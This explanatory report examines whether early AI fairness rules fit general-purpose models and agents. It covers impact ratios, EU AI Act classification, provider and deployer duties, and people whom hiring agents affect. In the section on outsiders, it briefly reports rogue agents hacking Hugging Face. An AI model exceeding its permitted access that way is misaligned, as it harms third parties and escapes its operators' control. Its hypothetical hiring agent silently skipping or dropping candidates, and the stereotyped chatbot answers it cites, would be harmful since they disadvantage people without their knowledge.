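# Do AI rules written for fairness in automated decisions work for general-purpose models and agents?

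## What did the early AI fairness rules assume?

Between about 2016 and 2021, lawmakers and officials in Europe and North America wrote the first rules aimed specifically at artificial intelligence. These fairness-era rules dealt with automated decisions about people, in which software scored defendants, job applicants or benefit claimants, sometimes with a bias against one group and often by a method that outsiders could not inspect. The drafters had task-specific systems in mind, each built to predict or score one defined thing. Since about 2022, the best-known AI products have been chat assistants and software agents that run on general-purpose models. Such a model can draft a contract, write code or rank job applicants, although nobody built it for any of those jobs. Many of the early rules remain in force, and they can apply when an employer or a public office uses one of these newer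 products to make decisions about people.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that a decade of regulatory tools relies on assumptions about task-specific AI that often fail for general-purpose AI. They also explain why one set of rules could plausibly cover many task-specific systems. A hiring tool, a credit scorer and a tenant-screening program may be engineered differently, but each helps somebody make a decision about a person, so they raise the same concerns about fairness, transparency and accountability.

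### The cases behind the rules

ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, published in May 2016, drew more attention than any other investigation. It examined COMPAS, a Northpointe product that scored defendants' risk of reoffending using 137 questions, none of which asked about race. The reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, for over 7,000 people arrested there in 2013 and 2014, and looked up who faced new charges within two years. The scores were wrong about equally often for Black and white defendants, but in different directions. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as lower risk.

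Northpointe disputed the analysis, and a published rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, concluded that the story relied on faulty statistics and had failed to show racial bias in COMPAS. The dispute was about how to analyse the data, but the data were easy to get because every defendant had a score, a recorded race and a criminal record that reporters could look up two years later.

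In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that classify faces in photographs as male or female. The two standard image collections they examined were 79.6% and 86.2% lighter-skinned people, so they assembled a more balanced one. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of the darker-skinned women in the new collection and at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men.

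The third case came from hiring. In *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters that an Amazon team had been building programs since 2014 to rate job candidates from one to five stars. The team made 500 models for particular job functions and locations and trained them on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. The models learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon removed that effect but could not be sure that others would not appear, and it had disbanded the team by early 2017.

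Legislators and campaigners openly drew on such stories. When Wyden (2019) introduced a bill on algorithms in the US Senate, he credited "a flood of news reports and investigations" with bringing the problem to light, and named hiring, mortgages and jail as the decisions at stake. The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit group, cited the Amazon story in its submission to New York City when the city was writing detailed rules for hiring software (New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, 2023).

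### Five early instruments

The European Union adopted its *General Data Protection Regulation* in April 2016, slightly before all three cases. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions cover contracts, decisions that other laws authorise and explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision.

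Canada's federal government then set rules for its own departments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021), in effect since April 2019, covers any system used to recommend or make an administrative decision about a client. The department must complete an impact assessment before the system goes live, test the data for unintended bias, and explain the results to the people affected. The assessment assigns the system one of four levels based on how serious and how reversible its effects are, and higher levels carry greater duties.

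Wyden's bill, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, would have had the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, require companies to assess sensitive algorithms for accuracy, bias and discrimination and to correct any problems they found. Congress did not pass it. The House version, the U.S. Congress' *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019* (2019), never left subcommittee.

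The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144* (2021) prohibits employers from using an automated tool to screen job candidates or employees up for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice before using the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

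The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for an AI Act was the most ambitious text. It sorted AI systems by use, banning a few practices and reserving the heaviest duties for high-risk systems, including those for hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. A system's category depended largely on its intended purpose, meaning the use its maker specified. The proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The EU's legislators added one during the negotiations.

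### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

Local Law 144 rests on disparate impact, an idea from American employment law. A practice has a disparate impact when it is neutral on its face but disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. For example, a minimum height for a job doesn't mention sex, but far more women than men fail to meet it. Nobody has to prove that the employer meant to exclude women.

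Since 1978, US regulations called the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures have included a rule of thumb for spotting such effects. The rule compares the rates at which groups are selected. If one group's rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate, federal agencies will generally regard the gap as evidence of adverse impact, according to the text published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination (EEOC, 2024). The group's rate divided by the highest rate is called the impact ratio.

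Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and a screening tool moves 80 of the men and 45 of the women to the next stage.

| | Applied | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 80 | 80 ÷ 200 = 40% | 1.00 |
| Women | 150 | 45 | 45 ÷ 150 = 30% | 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75 |

The ratio of 0.75 is below 0.8, so the tool fails the rule of thumb. Three more successful women would have brought it to exactly 0.8. The Guidelines allow for the possibility that a few people can change the result. A smaller gap can still count against the employer if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. In the example, a standard test for the difference between two proportions gives a z-score of about 1.93, just below the conventional threshold of 1.96. With ten times as many applicants and the same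 rates, the impact ratio would still be 0.75, but the z-score would be about 6.1 and chance would no longer be a credible explanation.

A low ratio isn't conclusive either, because an employer can defend the procedure by validating it, for instance with data showing that scores predict job performance. Under the EEOC text, an employer choosing between two procedures that serve it about equally well should use the one with less adverse impact.

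New York City kept the comparison of selection rates but dropped the 0.8 threshold. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. For a tool that scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. The department's example has 2,571 applicants of known sex. Women's ratio to men is 0.979, and the only ratio below 0.8 is that of Native American women, of whom 7 out of 17 advanced. If one more had advanced, their ratio would have risen from 0.789 to about 0.90. An auditor may also leave this group out of the ratios because it makes up less than 2% of the data, provided the summary gives its numbers and the reason. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the department's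 questions and answers for employers, explains that the law requires no particular response to the ratios, so any duty to act on them has to come from ordinary discrimination law.

Federal agencies are withdrawing their half of this structure. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines from January 2027, though other agencies could keep applying them. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* describes a proposed rescission already under White House review. The FTC, which the 2019 bill would have put in charge, has given up disparate-impact cases altogether, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. These policy decisions don't settle whether the method would work on newer systems.

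### What the calculation takes for granted

Calculating an impact ratio takes only four counts, but those counts don't exist unless the tool and the way people use it meet several conditions.

The early rules assumed that a tool does one task. "Advanced" has to mean the same thing for all 350 applicants, or the two rates can't be compared. The New York City Council wrote this assumption into its definition, which covers tools that issue "simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation". According to the Wang paper, a single task lets testers know what the system should get right and define the range of inputs it will receive, and it lets a second team with the same data repeat the test.

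The early rules also assumed that there was a group to count. The example has denominators of 200 and 150 because people applied and the employer knows their sex. New York's law similarly protects candidates who have applied for a specific position. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection therefore tells employers that the audit and notice duties do not apply to software that scans a bank of CVs or invites people to apply. Auditors may not fill gaps in the data by guessing anyone's race or sex. The groups come from the EEO-1 report, a federal form on the make-up of a company's workforce, and the EEOC (2026) has proposed to end the requirement to file it.

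The rules also assumed that the tool would stay the same, because an audit describes past behaviour and an employer relies on it for future decisions. In New York, an employer can rely on an audit for a year, and one that has never used the tool may even rely on results from other employers. When numbers are small, the Uniform Guidelines similarly allow evidence from a longer period or from a procedure "used in the same manner in similar circumstances elsewhere". Pooling evidence this way makes sense for a written test or a fixed scoring formula. Canadian officials did expect change, and their directive requires a department to update its assessment when a system's functionality or scope changes, but they treated change as an occasional event that the department would know about.

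Each group must also have a rate. In the example, each person is either advanced or not, and in a New York audit of a scoring tool, each person scores either above the median or not. The auditor can then calculate each group's rate by counting people, without reading their CVs.

A fifth assumption, which the arithmetic does not cover and the drafters seldom stated, was that the system produces an output and a person acts on it. The early cases all fit this pattern. Amazon's recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but, according to Dastin's sources, never relied on them alone. In one of the Wisconsin cases that ProPublica described, a judge saw a defendant's COMPAS scores, rejected a plea deal for a year in jail, and imposed two years in prison. On appeal he cut the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have given that in the first place without COMPAS. The scores had plainly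 influenced him, but he passed the sentence himself and could be held to account for it in open court.

Several of the instruments regulate that hand-over from machine to person. Canada's directive requires a human to make the final decision at the two highest impact levels. New York's rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached by other means, including human judgment. Worker and business representatives both criticized that wording in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's consultation. Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm that represents workers, predicted that employers would escape the law by describing every tool as one factor among many. The US Chamber of Commerce's technology arm wanted the rule to cover a tool only if the employer relied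 on its output alone. The city kept all three tests, and the law firm's objection still has force, because an outsider can rarely see how much weight a recruiter gave to a score.

Article 22 deals with decisions made without a human, and Canada permits such decisions at its two lower levels. In both cases, the drafters still pictured a system that returns an answer about a known person, such as a refusal of credit. Their main remedy was to have a human review the answer afterwards.

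### How general-purpose models differ

To build a task-specific system, developers usually collect examples and pair each with the right answer. For a CV scorer, the examples might be old applications, each marked with whether the applicant got the job. Choosing what kind of answer to use sets the task before training starts, so a customer who wants to predict something else, such as how long a new employee will stay, will usually need a new model.

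Self-supervised training needs no such column, because the text itself supplies the answers. The developer takes a very large body of text and trains the model to fill in hidden words or to predict each next word from the ones before. To do this well across so much text, the model has to form an internal representation of how words relate. Wang and colleagues explain that this representation later lets the model perform tasks it was not trained for. Further training on a smaller set of examples, called fine-tuning, can make it better at some of these tasks. The company that fine-tunes the model and its original developer do not need to know about each other's work. Building the model and choosing its task thus become separate steps, often taken by different parties, and choosing the task can consist of typing one sentence.

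In this report, as in the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform many distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. A general-purpose system, such as a chat assistant, is a product built on such a model that can itself serve many purposes. An agent pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and taking actions, with limited human supervision.

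The Act divides responsibility between two main roles. The provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer, called the "user" in the 2021 proposal, uses the system under its own authority in the course of its work. These roles are easy to separate for a task-specific product, because the provider fixes the task and the deployer supplies the cases. With a general-purpose product, the deployer may also choose the task.

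The old concerns about discrimination still apply when a bank or an employer uses a general-purpose model to rank people, as Wang and colleagues accept. A general-purpose model fine-tuned to predict one thing may look from the outside much like the tools of 2018. The harder cases arise when the customer uses the model's ability to do many different tasks.

### One employer, two systems

An employer hiring a supervisor in 2021 might buy a CV-scoring tool that a vendor has trained on past applications for similar jobs. The vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The tool scores the 200 men and 150 women from the earlier example. A recruiter then reads the applications of the 80 men and 45 women above the cut-off and decides whom to interview. An auditor checking whether the tool disadvantages women has a defined task, a known set of applicants, a fixed version of the tool and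 the selection rates for men and women, and can ask the recruiter how she used the scores.

In 2026 the same job falls vacant. This time a manager asks a general-purpose agent, sold by one company and running on another company's model, to find five good candidates and schedule interviews. The agent drafts its own list of what a good supervisor needs. It searches professional networking sites and the firm's old applications, opens some profiles and skips others, writes to a number of people, answers their questions about pay and shifts, and drops those who are slow to reply. By the end of the afternoon it has scheduled five interviews, although nobody has applied for the job and the manager has not yet read a CV.

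## What is a general-purpose system's intended purpose?

Whether EU law treats the agent that booked those five interviews as high-risk depends mostly on what its seller wrote about it. The AI Act sorts systems by intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider". The evidence for that use is the provider's own instructions, advertising, sales documents, public statements and technical documentation. When customers use a system in another way that the provider could have expected, the Act calls this "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and does not count it as part of the intended purpose.

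The definition suits a CV scorer, because a vendor can hardly sell one without saying that it scores CVs. A chat assistant, however, may come with no stated use, or with a claim that it helps with almost anything. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is the most detailed official attempt to deal with such products, and it explains each step of the classification.

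### How the Act classifies a system

The provider must classify its own system before selling it or putting it into service. Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the law requires an outside body to check the product. Article 6(2), which is the relevant provision for hiring, covers stand-alone systems whose intended purpose is listed in Annex III.

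Annex III names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. It lists specific uses in each area, and a system with no listed use is not high-risk under Annex III, even if it works in the same field. The uses listed under employment include recruiting and selecting people, for example by filtering applications, evaluating candidates or targeting job advertisements.

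Article 6(3) lets a provider take a listed system out of the high-risk class if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing proper human review, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The European Commission wants these conditions read narrowly. No system that profiles people can use the exemption. Profiling means any automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can reopen the classification and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the duties for high-risk systems.

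The draft gives several examples from recruitment. It treats software that searches professional networking sites and produces a shortlist as high-risk, but exempts software that only schedules interviews. A tool that writes job descriptions is exempt if a recruiter supplies the tasks and qualifications, but high-risk if it determines the necessary qualifications itself. The agent in the hiring example set its own criteria and searched for people who met them. That plainly belongs in Annex III, but the Act classifies a system by what its provider intended.

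### A system that names no use

A teacher could ask a chat assistant to grade an essay that counts towards a final mark, a loan officer could ask the same assistant whether a customer is likely to repay, and a judge could ask it how the law applies to the facts of a case. All three uses are in Annex III, but the assistant's provider may not have mentioned any of them.

The same request can fall inside or outside Annex III depending on who makes it. The European Commission treats a tool that helps job-seekers tailor a CV to a vacancy as outside Annex III, because the candidate controls the tool and the employer plays no part. If a recruiter gives a chat assistant the same CV and vacancy and asks how well they match, the assistant is evaluating a candidate. The model and documents are identical in both cases, and the answer may be too. A provider that has to classify the assistant before selling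 it cannot know whether a job-seeker or a recruiter will make the request.

The provider could argue that a product with no stated hiring use has no hiring purpose. Accepting this argument would reward providers for being vague, because a vendor that honestly labelled its CV scorer would take on the full set of high-risk duties, while a company whose more capable product did the same job would take on none.

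### The Commission's draft answer

Paragraph 12 of the draft rejects this argument. If a provider's materials present a system as broadly applicable, and do not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of its intended purpose and class the system as high-risk. This applies in particular where the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote them. Limits on use have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the materials.

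Suppose an agent's seller forbids recruitment in its terms of service but has a video on its home page of the agent finding salespeople to hire. The exclusion fails, and the agent is high-risk from the day it goes on sale. If the seller consistently states on its home page, in the manual, in the contract and through its sales staff that the agent is not for recruitment, the exclusion should hold.

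Paragraph 12 closes the obvious gap but fits awkwardly with the text around it. The Act puts foreseeable misuse outside the intended purpose, yet paragraph 12 uses foreseeability to help decide what that purpose is. One possible answer is that misuse requires a limit on the intended purpose, and a product offered for everything has no such limit. The draft's Annex III chapter also repeats that the provider defines the purpose, and that a system cannot be high-risk if that definition leaves out the listed uses.

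In the draft, the European Commission takes a different approach to elections, where Annex III lists systems intended to influence how people vote. A system must be aimed at influencing voters, not merely capable of it. A general-purpose chatbot stays outside the high-risk class if it has sufficient safeguards, such as replying that it cannot give voting advice. The test therefore depends on how the product behaves as well as on what the provider wrote about it. The draft's recruitment examples include no general-purpose assistant, so a provider cannot tell whether refusing to rank job candidates would also keep an assistant outside the high-risk class.

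None of this is settled. The European Commission published the draft guidelines for consultation on 19 May 2026. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from a compliance-software vendor, predicts that national authorities will start from the guidelines, so a provider that departs from them will need to document its reasons. The same guide says the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026. No final version appears to have come out by early December. The high-risk duties for Annex III systems start only on 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), so authorities have not yet had to enforce them against a general-purpose product.

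### Human involvement and systems made of several agents

The European Commission says that leaving the final decision to a person doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class, because a human reviewer doesn't change what the system is for. Human involvement matters only to the Article 6(3) exemption, where it can help to show that the system's own task is procedural or preparatory. An evaluation of candidates falls within Annex III if it appreciably influences the decision, for instance by producing a shortlist. One of the draft's examples of a high-risk system is a background-checking tool that sorts applicants into low, medium and high risk. Caseworkers formally review the files, but an employer may have excluded the "high risk" applicants before anyone opens theirs.

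New York's law covers a tool only if the employer gives its output enough weight, which outsiders can rarely check. The Commission's approach avoids this problem. The manager may choose freely among the agent's five candidates, but the agent has already selected whom the manager will meet.

The draft also says that if several parts together serve a listed use, the European Commission treats them as one system, so a provider cannot avoid the duties by splitting up its product. This expressly includes agents that coordinate through linked actions. Suppose the seller had built three agents, one to write the criteria, one to search for people and one to book interviews. The booking agent would be exempt if sold alone, but not as part of this chain. A function keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed material into the decision.

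This prevents providers from designing around the rules, but it doesn't supply a purpose where the provider has stated none. The linked actions must together serve "an intended high-risk purpose", which still depends on the provider's description. An employer might buy a search agent from one company and a calendar agent from another, then connect them in a way neither seller intended. The employer may then have developed a new system and put it into service for its own use, which would make the employer a provider under the Act's ordinary definition.

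### Does the provider or the user set the purpose?

The opposing reading is that the user sets the purpose, so a general-purpose agent has none until somebody gives it a task. On this view, the agent in the example became a hiring system when the manager asked it for five candidates, and the manager's firm should be responsible for what followed. Wang and colleagues' account of general-purpose models supports this reading because it separates building a model from choosing its task.

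There is also a practical argument against paragraph 12. The seller of a broad agent would have to meet the high-risk requirements for every foreseeable use listed in Annex III that it had not excluded. It would need separate tests for grading essays, judging creditworthiness and examining asylum claims, each with its own data and standard of accuracy. Few companies could do that, and most would exclude every listed use. The European Commission describes Annex III as a limited list that spares most AI systems from unnecessary burdens, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that could cover every widely sold assistant.

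The Act's wording is the main obstacle to the reading that users set the purpose, because Article 3(12) refers only to the provider's intention. Timing is another obstacle, because the provider must finish its checks before the first sale, when no user has typed anything. If users alone set the purpose, a company could sell a broad agent to thousands of employers, know that they were hiring with it, and never owe the duties that fall on a small vendor of CV scorers. The company is also the party that can change how the agent works.

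EU legislators have written a rule that depends less on the provider's stated purpose. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July to amend the AI Act, bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban holds each party responsible for what it controls. A provider breaks it if such output is the system's intended purpose, or if the output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of producing such output.

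The legislators did not extend this approach to hiring or any other use in Annex III. For those uses, the legal test is still the provider's intention, so the Commission's reading is stronger in law. The user reading, however, better describes how people use these products.

The two readings give the same result for the 2021 CV scorer, because the vendor and the employer both meant it to rank applicants. The result for the 2026 agent depends on the seller's materials.

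| What the seller's materials say | If the provider sets the purpose | If the user sets the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The agent handles any office task; nothing is excluded | High-risk when sold; the seller carries the provider's duties | High-risk once the manager asks for candidates; the employer is responsible |
| The terms exclude hiring, but the advertising shows it | High-risk when sold; the seller carries the provider's duties | High-risk once the manager asks for candidates; the employer is responsible |
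| All the materials exclude hiring | Not high-risk when sold; the employer may become the provider | High-risk once the manager asks for candidates; the employer is responsible |

The dispute matters most when the seller has not excluded use in hiring, or has excluded it inconsistently. If the seller excludes it consistently, both readings tend to put the burden on the employer.

### How an employer becomes a provider

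Article 25(1) transfers the provider's duties to another party if that party puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk, or changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk in a way that makes it high-risk. The third case expressly includes general-purpose systems. An employer that uses an agent for hiring when the agent's seller has clearly ruled out that use can therefore become the provider of a high-risk system.

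A high-risk provider's duties are heavy for a firm that only wanted to fill a vacancy. The provider must run risk-management and quality-management systems, write technical documentation and put the system through a conformity assessment. If the system relies on a trained model, the training data must meet the Act's quality criteria. In the example, neither the employer nor the company that sold it the agent trained the model, and the employer has never seen the data.

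It isn't clear that one typed request is enough to trigger all this. A firm that connects the agent to its applicant database and tells it to screen every vacancy has surely given it a new purpose. A manager who asks once for five names may only have misused it, since the Act treats an expected use outside the provider's purpose as foreseeable misuse. In that case the agent would not be a high-risk system, no one would be the provider of one, and the people the agent passed over would have none of the protections that come with high-risk status. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that will cover in more detail when each of the three situations arises.

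The July regulation also rewrote Article 25(2), which governs what the original provider owes to the new one. Under the European Union's amended text, the original provider ceases to be the provider of that specific system but must cooperate closely with its successor. It has to supply the information, technical access and other help that the new provider needs to comply and could reasonably expect. Where relevant, this includes:

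- technical documentation detailed enough to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including access for testing and validation

Without this help, an employer might not be able to comply at all. For example, the seller might tell the employer that the agent tends to skip people with career gaps, and the employer could then test the agent on invented profiles to see how often this happens.

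The exception largely removes that value in the cases where an employer is most likely to need it. The original provider owes no cooperation or documents if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A consistent exclusion therefore keeps the agent out of the high-risk class and frees the seller from having to help an employer that ignores the exclusion.

Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines limits this advantage. On the Commission's reading, if the seller's advertising contradicts its terms, the agent was high-risk from the start, so the seller cannot easily claim that the employer made it high-risk. The employer may also have an argument under Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a system or model used in it to agree in writing what information and access the supplier will give. The exception in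 paragraph 2 of the Article applies only to that paragraph. An employer that had become a provider could therefore claim that the agent's seller, or the developer of the underlying model, must still make such an agreement with it, though a company that had forbidden the use would have little reason to sign one.

### What exclusion clauses achieve

There is a fair case for letting sellers exclude uses. A company that built and tested an agent for office paperwork has no evidence about how the agent treats job applicants, and should say so. That warning may lead an employer to buy a specialised tool from a vendor that accepts the provider's duties. Making the employer responsible is not arbitrary either, because the employer chose the use and knows what the job involves.

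But the clause helps candidates only if the employer reads it and acts on it. A large firm with a legal department may block the use, but a small one may never discover that a manager's request made it a provider. If it does find out, the seller may lawfully refuse to give it the documents and access it needs to comply. The small firm is then responsible for the agent, though it is the party least able to test it. The candidates whose profiles the agent skipped are no better off, and the seller has little incentive to find out how many customers use the product for hiring.

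A seller can do more by building the exclusion into the product. The recitals of the July regulation list ways to prevent the banned images, including refusal training (teaching a model to decline certain requests), filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. An agent could similarly decline to shortlist people for a job. This would be harder to enforce than a refusal to give voting advice, because the manager could instead ask for five people worth talking to about shift work. An overly broad filter might also turn away a job-seeker who wanted help with a CV.

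The Act requires no such measures from a provider that has successfully excluded hiring. By itself, an exclusion clause mainly moves responsibility to the employer, and it protects applicants only if the employer obeys it or the seller enforces it. Paragraph 12 lists only documents, such as the instructions for use and the usage policy, so at present a seller could pass the test with an agent that will still find five candidates for anyone who asks. The Commission could change this in the final guidelines by accepting an exclusion only when the product's behaviour matches it.

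## Who is affected by a system that can be used on anyone?

The early rules were meant to protect people who could be identified because they had applied for something. When someone applies for a job, a loan or benefits, the organisation has a record of their name, contact details and, eventually, the outcome. New York's notice to candidates, Canada's explanations to clients and the GDPR's right to contest a decision all depend on that record, as do the selection rates that auditors compare.

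A general-purpose system can affect people who have not applied for anything, including its users. It can also affect people whom a user asks about, such as a job applicant whose CV a recruiter pastes into a chat assistant. An agent can even affect people who have never dealt with the user, such as those whose profiles it opened and skipped.

### Users

The early rules seldom treated the user as a possible victim of discrimination, because the user of a CV scorer was the recruiter. The user of a chat assistant is often the person its answers affect. A woman might ask whether she qualifies for a benefit, or what salary to request. If she gets a worse answer because of who she is, she may never apply, and there will be no decision by an organisation for her to contest.

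OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), a large early study of this risk, kept each request the same, changed the user's name and compared the answers. It covered 66 tasks and six models, with names that suggested one of two genders or one of four racial and ethnic groups. To keep real chats private, the researchers had a language model, GPT-4o, read them and judge whether differences between the answers reflected harmful stereotypes. On a set of public chats, human raters agreed with GPT-4o's judgments about gender more than 90% of the time, but less often about race and ethnicity.

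Answers were equally accurate whatever the user's name. Differences that GPT-4o rated as harmful stereotypes appeared in around 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% in some domains on older models. Open-ended requests such as "Write a story" produced them most often. GPT-4o rated fewer differences as racial stereotypes than as gender stereotypes, but that result is less certain because its ratings matched people's less well on race. OpenAI acknowledged that the study dealt mainly with English text and common US names, and that a chatbot may learn more about its user than a name.

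Later research shows that the way a test signals a user's identity can change its result. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) put 1,666 questions to seven models from 2024 and early 2025. They signalled the user's age, gender or race through names, explicit statements or earlier conversations, with two versions of each type of cue. On one health question, a Gemma 3 model answered yes to users with men's names and no to users with women's names, but it answered yes to both groups when earlier conversations signalled gender. Across all the questions, the cues gave broadly similar results, but they differed enough to change conclusions about bias. Explicit statements tended to produce larger gaps between groups than subtler cues.

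*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that even indirect cues give inconsistent results. One explanation it offers is that a cue changes other features of the language as well as suggesting a group. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses test conversations that contain no names and never state the user's group. Each message includes one hint about food, hobbies or culture. These hints are closer to what an assistant with a long memory learns about a regular user.

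Most of these tests have to invent their users. Weeber and colleagues took names from North Carolina's voter records, using a name only if 90% of the people who had it belonged to the relevant group. New York forbids auditors to guess a real applicant's group in this way. The guess harms no one in a laboratory test, but the result shows only how a model responds to a signal such as a name. It can't show how many real women got a worse answer, and a woman who did get one has no second answer to compare it with.

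### People whom users ask about

The early rules fit this group best. If fifty people apply for a job, the employer knows who they are, but it may not know which of them a recruiter evaluated with a chat assistant. One recruiter might paste in every CV, another only the doubtful ones, and a third none. Without knowing which applicants the assistant evaluated, the employer can't notify the right people or compare applicants who were evaluated in the same way. The assistant's provider may have the chats, but it can't easily tell which names in them belong to job applicants.

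An employer can solve most of this by requiring recruiters to use one approved tool that keeps records. But the EU AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so someone who privately asks an assistant whether a neighbour seems trustworthy has no obligations to that neighbour under the Act.

### Outsiders whom an agent reaches

Agents sometimes affect people whom nobody meant to involve. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) mentions an extreme case in which rogue OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents doing ordinary office work can affect outsiders too. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that an agent running a whole recruitment process could have broad discretion over how it filters candidates and which tools it uses to assess them.

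Suppose the agent that booked the five interviews first ran a search that returned 400 profiles, then opened 60 of them and wrote to 20 people.

| What the agent did | People | What they would notice | What could identify them later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booked an interview | 5 | An invitation | The calendar |
| Wrote, then dropped them | 15 | Messages that stopped | The message history |
| Opened the profile but did not write | 40 | Usually nothing | A log of the pages it opened |
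| Received the profile in search results but did not open it | 340 | Nothing | A saved copy of the results |
| Never found the profile | Unknown | Nothing | Nothing in the agent's records |

Article 26(11) of the Act requires a deployer that uses a high-risk system from Annex III to make decisions about people, or to help make them, to tell those people that it is doing so. An employer with an application form can do this in one line on the form. To notify the 40 people whose profiles the agent opened, the employer using it would have to go through the log, find their contact details and tell them that software had considered them for a job they hadn't sought. Whether the duty extends to the other 340 is debatable. The agent may have made no judgment about them beyond stopping at the sixtieth result, and the networking site had set the order of the results.

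Under the GDPR, an organisation that obtains someone's personal data from another source must normally tell them within a month, unless doing so would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. Anyone may also ask an organisation what data it holds about them. But a supervisor content in her current job would have no reason to ask a firm she had never heard of. She would probably learn that the agent had passed her over only if a regulator or court obtained the records, and these might not show why. The Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that this requirement does not explicitly address fairness.

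### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU AI Act makes some deployers work out whom a high-risk system will affect before they use it. It applies to public bodies, and to private companies that provide public services, in every area of Annex III except critical infrastructure. It also applies to organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

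The firm in the hiring example has no such duty because Article 27 does not cover ordinary private employers. A city council that used the same agent to hire a supervisor would have to do an assessment if the agent counted as high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise this gap and point out that the article also omits private education. CECU, a Spanish consumer federation, similarly objects to the article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025).

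The council would have to describe the process in which it will use the agent, how long and how often it will use it, and how people will oversee it. It would also have to list the categories of people and groups likely to be affected "in the specific context", the specific risks of harm to them, and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The council's answer to the question about groups would be more useful if it named the people whom the agent's methods might put at a disadvantage, such as those with career gaps, those with little presence online, or shift workers who can't reply to a message for eight hours. "Applicants for supervisor posts" would be wrong because nobody has applied, and "people with profiles on professional networking sites" is accurate but could cover millions. The council can identify the disadvantaged groups only if it knows how the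 agent searches and when it stops considering someone. Under Article 27, deployers must take the provider's information into account, but a provider that has ruled out hiring as a use may not have to supply any.

Who is affected also depends on what the agent can access. In *The FRIA is coming*, an October 2026 article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Kumar draws on conversations with compliance teams, who could usually describe a system's model, vendor and intended use but were much less certain what it could access once it was connected to email, personnel files or legal documents. If the council gave the agent access to its personnel mailbox, the people affected could include referees and former employees whom nobody considered when filling in the form.

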